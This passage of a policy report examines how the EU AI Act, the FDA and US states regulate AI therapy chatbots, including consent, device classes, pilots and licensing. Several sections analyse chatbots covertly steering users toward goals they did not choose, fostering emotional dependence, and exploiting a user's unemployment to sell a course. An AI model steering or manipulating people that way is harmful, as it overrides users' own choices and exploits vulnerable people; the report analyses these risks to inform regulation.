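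"Medical treatment" excludes most coaching, since a coach's clients usually aren't ill. The treatment must also follow the law and medical standards, so a company cannot gain protection just by calling its product therapy. The wording on consent is less clear. "For example" suggests that consent is one of the things that law and medical standards may require, which leaves room for emergency or compulsory treatment that a country allows without it. The Commission is stricter and accepts subliminal techniques in psychological treatment only with explicit consent. Its reading is better for hidden techniques, because a patient who won't be able to notice the influence has a real chance to refuse it only beforehand.

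The sentence is in a recital. Recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. So if a therapy app clearly met all four conditions, its maker could not escape the ban by citing Recital 29 alone.

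The company would have to use the recital to argue that one of the conditions did not hold. For instance, it might argue that a patient who had explicitly agreed to a hidden technique had made an informed decision. The Commission accepts similar reasoning for software that uses subliminal techniques to teach languages, which it does not consider manipulative if users are told what it does and freely choose to use it.

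### How the exemption left the article

An earlier draft would have given companies a firmer defence because it exempted therapy within Article 5 itself. The European Parliament adopted that version, which Franklin and colleagues quote, on 14 June 2023. The Commission's original proposal had covered only subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments extended it to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to unintended effects.

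*The therapeutic caveat*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes this exemption as part of the law's final draft. But Article 5 of the Act, dated 13 June 2024, does not contain it. Negotiators therefore removed it in the year between those two texts, while Parliament and the EU's governments were agreeing on a common version. Recital 29 addresses a similar subject in different words.

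| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Article 5 | Recital 29 |
| Techniques it protects | Subliminal ones only | All those covered by the two manipulation bans |
| Purpose | "Approved therapeutical purposes" | Medical treatment, including psychological treatment |
| Consent | Specific informed consent, always required | Explicit consent, given as an example |
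| What has to qualify | The system's intended use | The practice as carried out |

The final wording protects more techniques than the draft, but less securely. It also removes an oddity in the draft, which would have exempted a therapy app that flashed hidden messages at a consenting patient but not one that used a manipulative technique the patient could notice. The last row matters most for abuse, because a company controls how it describes a product's intended use but cannot make a practice meet medical standards by changing the description.

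### The Commission's smoking chatbot

The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier lifestyle and away from smoking. Users may feel some physical discomfort and stress as they quit. The Commission concludes that significant harm is unlikely, because the discomfort is temporary and unavoidable and the long-term benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits.

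The conclusion is right for most smokers, since nicotine withdrawal is unpleasant but seldom dangerous. The argument for it is weaker, because Article 5 contains no rule that lets a company offset significant harm with health benefits. If quitting causes only discomfort, the fourth condition is not met and the benefits are irrelevant.

The example also assumes an ordinary smoker. Smoking speeds up the breakdown of clozapine, an antipsychotic, so a patient who suddenly quits can end up with dangerous levels in the blood. A mental health chatbot is likely to have such patients among its users. Applying the same reasoning to Owen's whisky would be dangerous, since sudden withdrawal could kill him. A company can't rely on the example without checking who its users are and what they are giving up.

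The Commission does not mention whether the smokers agreed to subliminal techniques. Its guidance on medical treatment requires explicit consent for such techniques, but consent isn't needed here because harm is unlikely. Under Article 5, consent to hidden influence is therefore essential only when the influence would otherwise be harmful enough to ban. The Commission justifies the influence on the smokers by the improvement to their health, but does not address who authorizes it. Other EU laws on data protection and consumer rights still apply, and may require companies to tell people more.

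### Three products

Suppose Owen lives in Dublin, where the Act applies, and his doctor prescribes an app that treats depression with behavioural activation. This therapy fits what the Commission calls lawful persuasion because it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Recital 29 would matter only if the app also used a manipulative technique and Owen suffered, or was likely to suffer, serious harm. The company would then have to show that the technique was part of a lawful treatment that met medical standards, and would be wise to have his explicit consent.

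The company could not use the recital to defend a feature designed to keep Owen chatting at midnight, because that is not part of treating depression. It also could not easily excuse false information as an accidental error by the model. The Commission is lenient towards systems that accidentally produce false information if their makers warn users and add safeguards, but not towards systems intended for sensitive uses such as health.

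If Owen instead downloads a wellness coach whose maker says it treats nothing, the maker can hardly claim the exemption for medical treatment. It may not need the exemption, because the Commission accepts that a companion app can be humanlike and engaging if it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. As an example of potential psychological harm, the Commission describes a different app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour.

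The coach might say "one more thing" whenever Owen tries to leave. Months of lost sleep might be significant harm for a depressed man, though one late night is not, and the Commission lists insomnia among the possible results of addictive design. A regulator would still need evidence that the messages caused the lost sleep, which would be hard to get because Owen slept badly before he downloaded the app. Article 5(1)(b) might be easier to apply if the coach waited until an employer turned him down and then sold him a €900 confidence course. The coach would be exploiting his unemployment, and the loss could be significant for someone without a wage.

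If a smoker asks ChatGPT for help with quitting, ordinary advice and encouragement are lawful persuasion because the smoker has chosen the goal. Recital 29 probably doesn't apply, since this is not medical treatment, but the advice is lawful without it. By the Commission's reasoning, the chatbot could even covertly steer most smokers toward quitting without breaking the ban. It could do the same to someone who only mentioned cigarettes while working out a household budget and never authorized the influence, because Article 5 does not require companies to get permission for influence that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

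The ban would probably also fail to cover a chatbot that exploited the smoker's fear of dying to sell overpriced nicotine gum, because the financial loss would be small. EU consumer law would be more useful because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices even when they do not cause significant harm.

Different authorities would supervise these products. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. National authorities would normally supervise a wellness coach that a start-up built on another company's model.

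### Could a company call anything therapy?

In 2023, Franklin and colleagues objected to Parliament's exemption. They agreed that some psychiatric tools may need persuasion or manipulation to work, but warned that a company could write a therapeutic purpose into its terms of service and then use subliminal techniques for other ends. A mental health app might, for example, build psychological profiles of its users for targeting. They called for a licensing scheme for therapeutic AI and noted that only Belgium and Germany then had national frameworks for assessing digital therapeutics.

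*The therapeutic caveat* adds that this could happen without outside checks. EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and manufacturers can themselves certify most products in class I, the lowest. A company might claim that its app is therapeutic, put it in class I and sell it without independent evidence that it helps anyone.

The final wording answers part of this objection, because terms of service cannot make a practice lawful or bring it up to medical standards. But legislators also dropped the word "approved". Recital 29 doesn't require anyone to accept a company's claim before the product goes on sale, so a regulator may have to dispute the claim afterwards.

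Much of the remaining protection comes from Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organization that certifies products, must review such software. For this reason, even *The therapeutic caveat* says a manipulative therapy tool is highly unlikely to be in class I. A company that says its app treats depression generally needs outside review. If it denies that the app is a treatment to avoid review, it weakens its claim to Recital 29.

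This reply is good but incomplete. A company might argue that its chatbot belongs in class I because it delivers exercises rather than information used to make decisions. Notified bodies also focus on safety and performance, so an app could pass their review and still steer patients in ways they had not agreed to.

In July 2026, legislators amended the Act but left both manipulation bans unchanged. Most member states that the Commission consulted had seen no need to change the list of banned practices, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They also had little experience with the bans, since the rules for enforcing them did not apply until August 2026. The amendment added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December, according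 to the law firm Cooley. The amendment also delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

A change to Rule 11 that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could matter more for therapy. A Commission official told a meeting covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to keep software with limited impact on patients out of the higher classes. The consultancy deGRANDSON expects most medical software to end up in class I as a result. That prediction may be too sweeping for software that treats depression, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according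 to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

If therapy apps moved into class I, they would no longer need a notified body's review. They would also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements due in 2028, because the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs such a review. Legislators could prevent this by stating in Rule 11 that software for treating mental illness belongs at least in class IIa.

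## How do medical-device regulators authorize AI therapy?

In the United States, as in the EU, a company's claims about its app help determine whether regulators review it. The FDA sorts health software mainly by its intended use, meaning its maker's purpose for it. Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Major depression counts as a disease, but ordinary stress after a bad week at work does not.

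### Three groups of software

At the FDA's November 2025 meeting on AI therapy, *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025) gave the agency's advisers an example from each of three groups.

| Group | Example | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress | Leaves it alone |
| Device under enforcement discretion | An app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety a coping "Skill of the Day" | Chooses not to enforce the device rules |
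| Device under active oversight | An app that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment by a clinician | Reviews it before sale |

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's decision not to enforce a requirement that would otherwise apply. The "Skill of the Day" app is legally a device because it helps people manage a diagnosed illness, but the FDA considers the risk too low to justify enforcement. This middle group also includes software that gives motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a briefing paper for the same meeting. A company might use that example to defend a chatbot that draws out a recovering drinker's reasons to stay sober, but the FDA probably had simpler software in mind, such as apps that send reminders.

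Suppose a company sells the same chatbot under two names. It advertises Evenings as a way to unwind after work and Uplift as a treatment for major depression. When Owen types "I can't face going out" into each, both suggest a ten-minute walk at four on Wednesday and ask him to rate his mood before and after. Evenings may not be a medical device, but Uplift needs FDA review before the company can sell it. A third version that only reminded people with diagnosed anxiety to practise skills they had learned in therapy might fall in the middle group.

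A disclaimer alone does not keep Evenings out of review, because the FDA can also infer a product's purpose from its design and from how the company distributes it. If Evenings gave every new user a depression questionnaire, and the company advertised it to people searching for antidepressants, officials could reasonably conclude that it was a treatment. But they would have to examine the app first. The briefing paper cites estimates that tens of thousands of apps monitor or support mental health, and the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices.

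The danger also depends more on the user than on how the app is advertised. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, health researcher Diana Zuckerman called the line between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. If Owen opens Evenings to unwind and writes at midnight that his son would be better off without him, he needs the same response that Uplift should give.

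### The existing rule for computerized therapy

The FDA's rule for computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders, 21 CFR 882.5801, dates from its 2017 decision on reSET, an app for substance use disorders. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists five later products under the same rule: reSET-O, which helps keep people with opioid addiction in treatment; Somryst, for chronic insomnia; MamaLift Plus, for postpartum depression; Rejoyn, for depression in people who take antidepressants; and Daylight, for generalized anxiety. All six products require a prescription.

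The FDA requires makers to provide clinical data, test the software, analyse what could go wrong with it, and write labels that explain how to use it. These measures are meant to reduce the risk that the treatment fails and the patient gets worse, that a software fault delays treatment, or that someone uses the product incorrectly.

reSET took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Later products can take an easier route, known as 510(k), if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which a maker has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without leaning on an earlier product.

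None of the six products uses AI, so a reviewer can read every lesson before a patient does, which is impossible with a chatbot that composes each reply afresh. The rule is also limited to therapy that accompanies a clinician's treatment. Zuckerman told the committee that 510(k) review is inappropriate for AI mental health tools and that the FDA should require randomized trials. She is right about 510(k), because comparing a chatbot with an app of fixed lessons reveals little about the replies the chatbot will generate. The first generative therapist would probably have to take the De Novo route anyway. The FDA's decision on that product will matter a great deal, because if the FDA authorizes it, rivals could use 510(k) to claim equivalence to it.

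### A patient who has refused therapy

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, to consider a chatbot that would not fit the existing rule. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient who has been diagnosed with major depression and is sometimes tearful as the stresses of life increase. The patient has consistently refused to see a therapist but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates conversation with a human therapist. The patient uses it alone at home and receives no other therapy.

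Committee members thought such a device could shorten waits and reach people in rural areas. They worried that it might miss signs of danger, invent advice or encourage overuse. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient thoroughly before prescribing it, including for physical illness and substance use that can contribute to the same symptoms. That examination might help Owen more than the chatbot would, since it could reveal his whisky drinking. Members also wanted doctor and patient to agree beforehand on what to do if the symptoms got worse, and suggested a button in the app for reaching help with one tap.

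Members asked for better trials than most AI therapy has had. They did not think a waiting list was a good enough comparison, so the Therabot trial, which used one, would not have satisfied them on its own. They wanted researchers to exclude as few patients as possible, to measure how well people function as well as their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and to count how often the software misses a dangerous situation. Testing would begin with clinicians overseeing the device.

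Once the device was on sale, the maker would have to watch for worsening performance, overuse, and gradual drift from the purpose the FDA had reviewed. The label would state that patients were not talking to a human therapist and explain how researchers had tested the device. Several members also wanted the label to name the underlying model.

The FDA's questions covered benefits and risks but not what the patient had refused. A patient might turn down therapy because it costs too much or because he is ashamed to cry in front of a stranger, and a chatbot could solve either problem. But if he dislikes the idea of anyone working on his motives, a doctor who prescribes the chatbot would be prescribing what he refused. His willingness to "try software" might mean only that he expected something like a sleep diary. The doctor therefore needs to ask why he refused therapy.

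The FDA then asked about wider uses, and members grew more cautious as the doctor's role shrank.

| Change to the device | Members' response |
|---|---|
| Sell it over the counter to people with a diagnosis | Consider it only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a way to verify the diagnosis |
| Let it diagnose and treat depression without a clinician | Much riskier; it would have to agree closely with clinicians' diagnoses, rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts |
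| Let it do the same for several conditions that involve sadness | Riskiest of all; it would need a very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| Prescribe it to people aged 21 or under | Riskier than for adults; it would need large trials in young people, a design for each age group and continuous oversight by clinicians |

A person who buys a chatbot because he feels sad may have an underactive thyroid, and the committee did not think AI could reliably rule out such causes. Models have improved since then, but checking for a thyroid problem still requires a blood test. Members also feared that poorer people would get chatbots while others got human care.

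Because the FDA's question covered everyone up to 21, the stricter standard would apply to a 20-year-old who can consent to treatment without her parents. Members recognized that a chatbot could help someone like Maya when stigma or a parent's resistance keeps her from seeing a therapist. But they were strongly uncomfortable with selling her one over the counter or letting it treat her without a clinician.

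### How much regulation?

Companies at the meeting mostly asked for less regulation or faster decisions. Thomas Hull, the psychologist who presented Slingshot AI's app Ash, argued that existing FDA policy deals with the main risks of wellness tools. He urged the committee to affirm that generative wellness apps can remain in the low-risk category. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screens for depression by analysing voices, complained of long reviews and unclear routes to payment.

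Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the FDA to be stricter. He said the agency had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and that any AI therapy tool needs rigorous clinical trials. He also said children and adolescents should not use autonomous tools until researchers have shown that the tools are safe and effective in adults.

Hull and Abrams were partly talking about different products. Ash is for stress and relationships, while Abrams was especially concerned about tools that treat serious disorders on their own. A stress app that depressed people use is a harder case. Hull relied on Ash's warnings, which also tell people to use it alongside professional care. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings, and the patient in the FDA's scenario gives some reason to agree with her.

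Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, made a better argument against very strict rules. He warned against allowing therapy chatbots only on prescription, noting that people already use unregulated models widely. If the FDA makes purpose-built chatbots too hard to sell, many of those people will keep using ChatGPT instead of finding a therapist.

Abrams also feared that companies would use FDA authorization to avoid responsibility when an autonomous device harmed someone. How far they could do so depends on how the FDA authorized the device. In 1996 the US Supreme Court let state-law claims proceed against a device cleared through 510(k), but in 2008 it held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks many such claims. Injured patients could therefore have the fewest legal remedies when the device went through the strictest review.

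### Treating patients before authorization

While the FDA works out its rules, it is letting a few companies treat patients with devices it has not authorized, through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Joining the pilot does not count as marketing authorization, and the FDA has not found the devices safe and effective for their uses in the pilot. It agrees not to enforce certain requirements, such as review before sale, while a company offers its device through ACCESS, a payment programme within Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. The company needs authorization before it can offer the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS.

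The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires a company to be based in the United States and have a device that is close to ready for use. The device must accompany outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises and must not present a potential for serious risk. In mental health, the pilot covers depression and anxiety. The FDA also looks for a "reasonable expectation" that the device could help patients, which is much less than proof that it does.

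The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine. MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four work in mental health. SonderMind offers a smartphone app to adults who also receive therapy or medication. Limbic offers Unpacked, in which AI itself delivers the therapy. Limbic is based in London, but the FDA counts a manufacturer as American if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps the required records at a registered US facility.

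Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Unpacked as a service in which an AI voice delivers CBT in scheduled 20-minute phone calls. Patients can use a landline and need no internet connection. Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take over. If they judge a patient to be at immediate risk, they follow established emergency procedures, according to a company announcement in City AM. The announcement gave 27 August 2026 as the service's start date.

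According to Innolitics, Unpacked excludes patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, among others, as well as patients over 80 who show signs of frailty. Patients must also speak English. These limits make the service safer, but they conflict with the committee's wish for studies that exclude as few people as possible. Good results from Unpacked would be weak evidence of how it would affect the patients it excludes.

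The value of the supervision depends on how many patients each clinician has. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, says AI lets the company support many more people by reducing its reliance on the supply of clinicians. Suppose one clinician supervises 50 patients who each have two calls a week. Listening to all 100 calls would take her more than 33 hours each week. She could read summaries instead, but if software wrote them, what she noticed would depend on what they included.

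### Who pays, and who agrees?

ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, and the amount depends on measured results. A Medicare official quoted in the FDA (2026) announcement of the first TEMPO participant said this rewards improvements in health rather than individual services. Limbic set up its own medical group so it could bill Medicare, and it waives the patient's share of the cost. Harper calls the payment rates fairly low and thinks Medicare almost assumes that companies will use new technology to get results more cheaply.

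A company paid this way has reason to help patients recover and much less reason to keep them on the phone, which is clearly better than selling attachment to a chatbot. But if Medicare pays for lower questionnaire scores, Unpacked's developers may be tempted, like the insurer in Owen's example, to treat only what the questionnaire measures. The scores would at least be harder to manipulate if someone outside the company collected them.

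Providers who use a device in the TEMPO pilot must obtain enhanced consent, which includes telling patients about the device's part in the pilot, according to the law firm Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. But the FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, which normally protect people in studies of new devices. An independent board may therefore never review the plan to collect data from patients, even if patients know they are trying an unauthorized product.

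Patients may also misunderstand who recommended the service. In Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, a pitch to groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for Medicare patients, the company offers to find suitable patients on a group's lists and "enroll them in your physician's name". A patient may accept because she thinks her own doctor chose the service for her. That is fair if he has considered her case, but otherwise the company is using her trust in him to sell its service.

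Participating companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA suggests that they set performance goals, plan their statistics in advance, and report new risks and harms regularly, perhaps every six months. It expects them to eventually apply for marketing authorization with these data and other evidence. However, its published list of useful information does not include a comparison group, so Unpacked's results could include improvement that would have happened anyway.

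The FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules also doesn't exempt a service from state law, and some states' bans on AI therapy may apply to Unpacked.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which it asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI across medicine. The agency stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA paper's 30 pages and 26 questions in detail.

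The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates as low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital rates much higher, even though the software only gives advice. Devices that patients use directly may count as riskier than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

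The FDA would judge how directive the software actually is, so companies could not escape the higher categories just by adding "talk to your doctor". It would also consider how a long conversation might drift from information into direction. This is a sensible approach to therapy. Dana's counsellor never told her to drink less, but a chatbot that asked "What would be better if you drank less?" would still be steering her towards a particular action. A company should not be able to call that chatbot non-directive just because it only asks questions.

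The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative software counts as a device, or which functions would fall under enforcement discretion. The two scales therefore don't determine whether anyone will review Evenings.

For software that does need review, the FDA proposes tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, beginning with large numbers of simulated cases. The tests could cover ten elements, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose, indicates when it is uncertain and works equally well for different groups of people. Missing someone in danger and sending everyone to hospital would both count as failures. One element covers communication, including empathy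 and coercive language.

The next stage would bring the tests closer to real care. A company might run the device on old patient records, let it produce answers that clinicians and patients don't see, have it talk to trained actors, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or run a trial with patients. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, and the FDA suggests that not every device would need a trial. Skipping the trial would be a mistake for therapy devices in most cases, because actors can judge whether a chatbot is kind and competent, but testing it on them can't show whether it relieves depression.

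Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to define what a device should do when its software's answers vary. A company has to decide this before it can set a pass mark. In therapy, much of the disagreement is about what the device should do. One expert might want an app to raise Owen's drinking on the first night, while another would wait for him to mention it. A panel of clinicians could agree on a good answer and still choose a different goal from Owen's.

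### Monitoring a model that changes

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and check for declining performance. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through review, strongly supports this approach because a trial tests one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small firm before it sells anything.

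Abrams had already argued against this kind of trade-off at the November meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and that companies should analyse how a model might drift before they sell it. Lenz adds that the agency has said before that later data can make up for gaps in early evidence, but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

Therapy chatbots need monitoring, but a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the kind of targeted harm seen in the experiments that trained models on users' ratings. Reviewers would do better to sample more heavily from users who seem dependent or distressed, or who use the chatbot unusually often.

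Updates also pose a problem because many companies build on another developer's model. If the developer changes the model, the therapy can change even if the device maker does nothing. The FDA suggests repeating the tests after a change. A company can also submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

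Model developers could also give the FDA confidential files about their systems, including known failures and a promise to announce updates. Device makers could cite a file with the developer's permission, but would still have to show that their own product works. Because the files would be voluntary, a therapy company also needs a contract that requires its supplier to give warning before changing the model.

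The FDA had not turned these ideas into policy by early November 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk on two scales but warns that a poorly calibrated system could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device centre has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

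As of 29 September, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI product to treat a mental illness, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), which is based on a check of the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices. Whether the FDA has authorized generative AI for anything else depends on what counts as generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that it had not, but Innolitics counts an UpDoc device that the agency cleared in December 2025. The device uses a language model for conversation and a fixed medical protocol for decisions. A therapy company could not easily copy that design, because therapy delivers treatment through conversation.

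### Germany and Britain

In Germany, public health insurers have to pay for therapy apps that doctors or psychotherapists prescribe from a national directory of digital health applications (DiGA). The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which apps to list. An app must already meet the EU's device rules, and its maker has to show that it improves patients' health or the way they receive care. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the institute can list the app provisionally, normally for a year, while the maker runs a study.

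This is a little like TEMPO, since patients use the app and insurers pay for it before the maker has proved it works. But a German company has to satisfy the device rules first, while TEMPO lets an American company postpone that step.

Britain separates permission to sell a device from advice on whether the National Health Service (NHS) should use it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, and independent organizations certify those above the lowest risk class. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. Its British product, Limbic Care, offers conversation and guided cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) exercises. That certification doesn't allow Limbic to sell the product as a treatment in the United States.

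The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using. Its early value assessments can recommend a promising product for use while researchers collect more evidence. One covers online forms and chatbots that gather information before someone's first appointment with NHS Talking Therapies, England's service for anxiety and depression. NICE assesses how these tools help clinicians assess patients, so a favorable assessment would not show that a chatbot could provide therapy.

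### What the reviews leave out

Device regulators mainly assess whether a product is safe and whether it works. Those questions bear on whether the app's influence is warranted, and good answers to them would protect Owen from a useless or dangerous app. Those answers are much weaker evidence of whether he has authorized the app to influence him.

The FDA's proposed risk scales depend on the harm from an "incorrect output", but software can steer someone without telling them anything incorrect. A chatbot could steer Dana by mentioning her broken sleep five times and her hour alone once, without making a factual mistake. The proposed test for coercive language might not catch this either, because the chatbot could use gentle words.

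Reviewers could easily check for such steering. They could give a chatbot two simulated clients who say the same things about alcohol but want different outcomes, and compare which of their remarks it repeats back to each. If it pushes both towards abstinence, the company should say so on the label. The advisory committee's suggested label would include what the device treats and that it isn't human, but not which outcome it favors. A company should also have to report a new version that favors a different outcome, even if it scores just as well on depression.

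A patient's disagreement with the clinician's goal can look like a safety problem. Scott lists failure to comply with a clinician's treatment plan among the hazards of generative therapy. Noncompliance is sometimes dangerous, as when a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking lithium, but a patient may also have thought about the plan and decided against it. A company that treats every refusal as a fault to fix will design software that pressures patients until they give in.

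The FDA considers patients' preferences when researchers collect them systematically. Such research can show, for example, that many people with depression care more about getting back to work than about a few points on a questionnaire. But to learn what Owen himself wants, the company has to ask him, and a reviewer could require proof that the app acts on his answer.

Device reviewers could require a company to state whose goal its software serves, then test whether the software does what the company says. They wouldn't need to decide which goals in life are worth having. If Unpacked works towards a score that Medicare pays for, patients should hear that before the first call.

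## Must a licensed clinician be in charge?

Device regulators review products, but American states license the people who may practise therapy. A chatbot could therefore pass FDA review and still be illegal in Illinois. Since 2025, state legislators have been deciding whether software may do a therapist's work and, if so, how closely a licensed clinician must supervise it.

### What a licence provides

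Clients can't easily judge a therapist in advance, especially while depressed. A licence assures them that the therapist has trained and passed an exam. Software can already match some of a therapist's skill, since the clinicians who read Limbic's text sessions scored its AI above the human therapists. But a state examines a person once and then relies on that person's judgement for decades, whereas it would have to examine every version of licensed software because a developer can replace a model overnight.

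Licensed therapists also have to keep confidences, avoid conflicts of interest and not abandon a client in a crisis, and in many states they must act if a client threatens to kill somebody. Legislators can impose similar duties on a company. Conflicts of interest are the hardest to deal with, because a company's shareholders want revenue. The owners of a private clinic want revenue too, but a therapist there risks her own licence if she obeys a manager who tells her to keep recovered clients coming back.

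Fining a large company $10,000 is a weak substitute for taking away a therapist's licence. But an order to withdraw a chatbot would protect all its users at once, which no licensing board can do by disciplining therapists one at a time.

A client can also sue a therapist for malpractice by showing that the treatment fell below the profession's standard. Courts have no such settled standard for chatbots, so people who sue developers rely mostly on product liability and consumer law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a case against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. California has since made some of these cases easier to bring. Under SB 1119, a companion chatbot law that the governor signed in September, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can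 sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

A developer could therefore supply much of what a licence provides if the law required it, but it couldn't easily supply a particular person who knows Owen and would have to explain to a licensing board why she let him stop drinking overnight.

### Illinois, Utah and Nevada

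Illinois took the strict approach in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not for "therapeutic communication" with clients. The Act defines this to include reflecting a client's thoughts, giving guidance, offering reassurance and working out goals together, which covers nearly everything Dana's counsellor did.

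Dana can't authorize software to conduct a session, even if she consents to it. The legislature has made that decision for her, however good the evidence for a particular product may be. She may agree in writing to let software transcribe her sessions, and the Act protects that choice well, because she can withdraw her consent and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as giving it.

The Act bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", with no exception for results that the professional reviews. Read literally, this clause might stop a therapist from using software that flags a client's message as suicidal, which could make therapy less safe.

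Utah leaves the decision to the user and regulates how the company behaves. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that converse much as a therapist would, if either the company presents them as able to treat or help manage a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe they can. A company can't avoid the second test with a disclaimer. The Evenings app, which its maker sells as a way to unwind, might well meet that test.

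The chatbot must state that it is AI before anyone first uses it, again after seven days without use, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell what users type, and may share their health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. It may not use what they type to choose which products to advertise to them, but it may use it to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. The app could therefore offer Owen its paid version on the night he mentions being lonely, as long as it labels the offer as an advertisement and doesn't tailor the pitch to what he said.

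ETO's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* also describes an affirmative defence, meaning a legal answer that can defeat a claim, for companies that adopt detailed policies and comply with them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that Utah had already made an agreement with a mental health chatbot for students under a programme that relaxes rules for new technology, and that this helped shape the law. The law's main gap is that a company has to tell Owen he is talking to software, but does not have to tell him what the software is steering him towards.

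Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) resembles Illinois's law but works differently. It bans AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care, or call it a therapist or counsellor. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
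|---|---|---|---|
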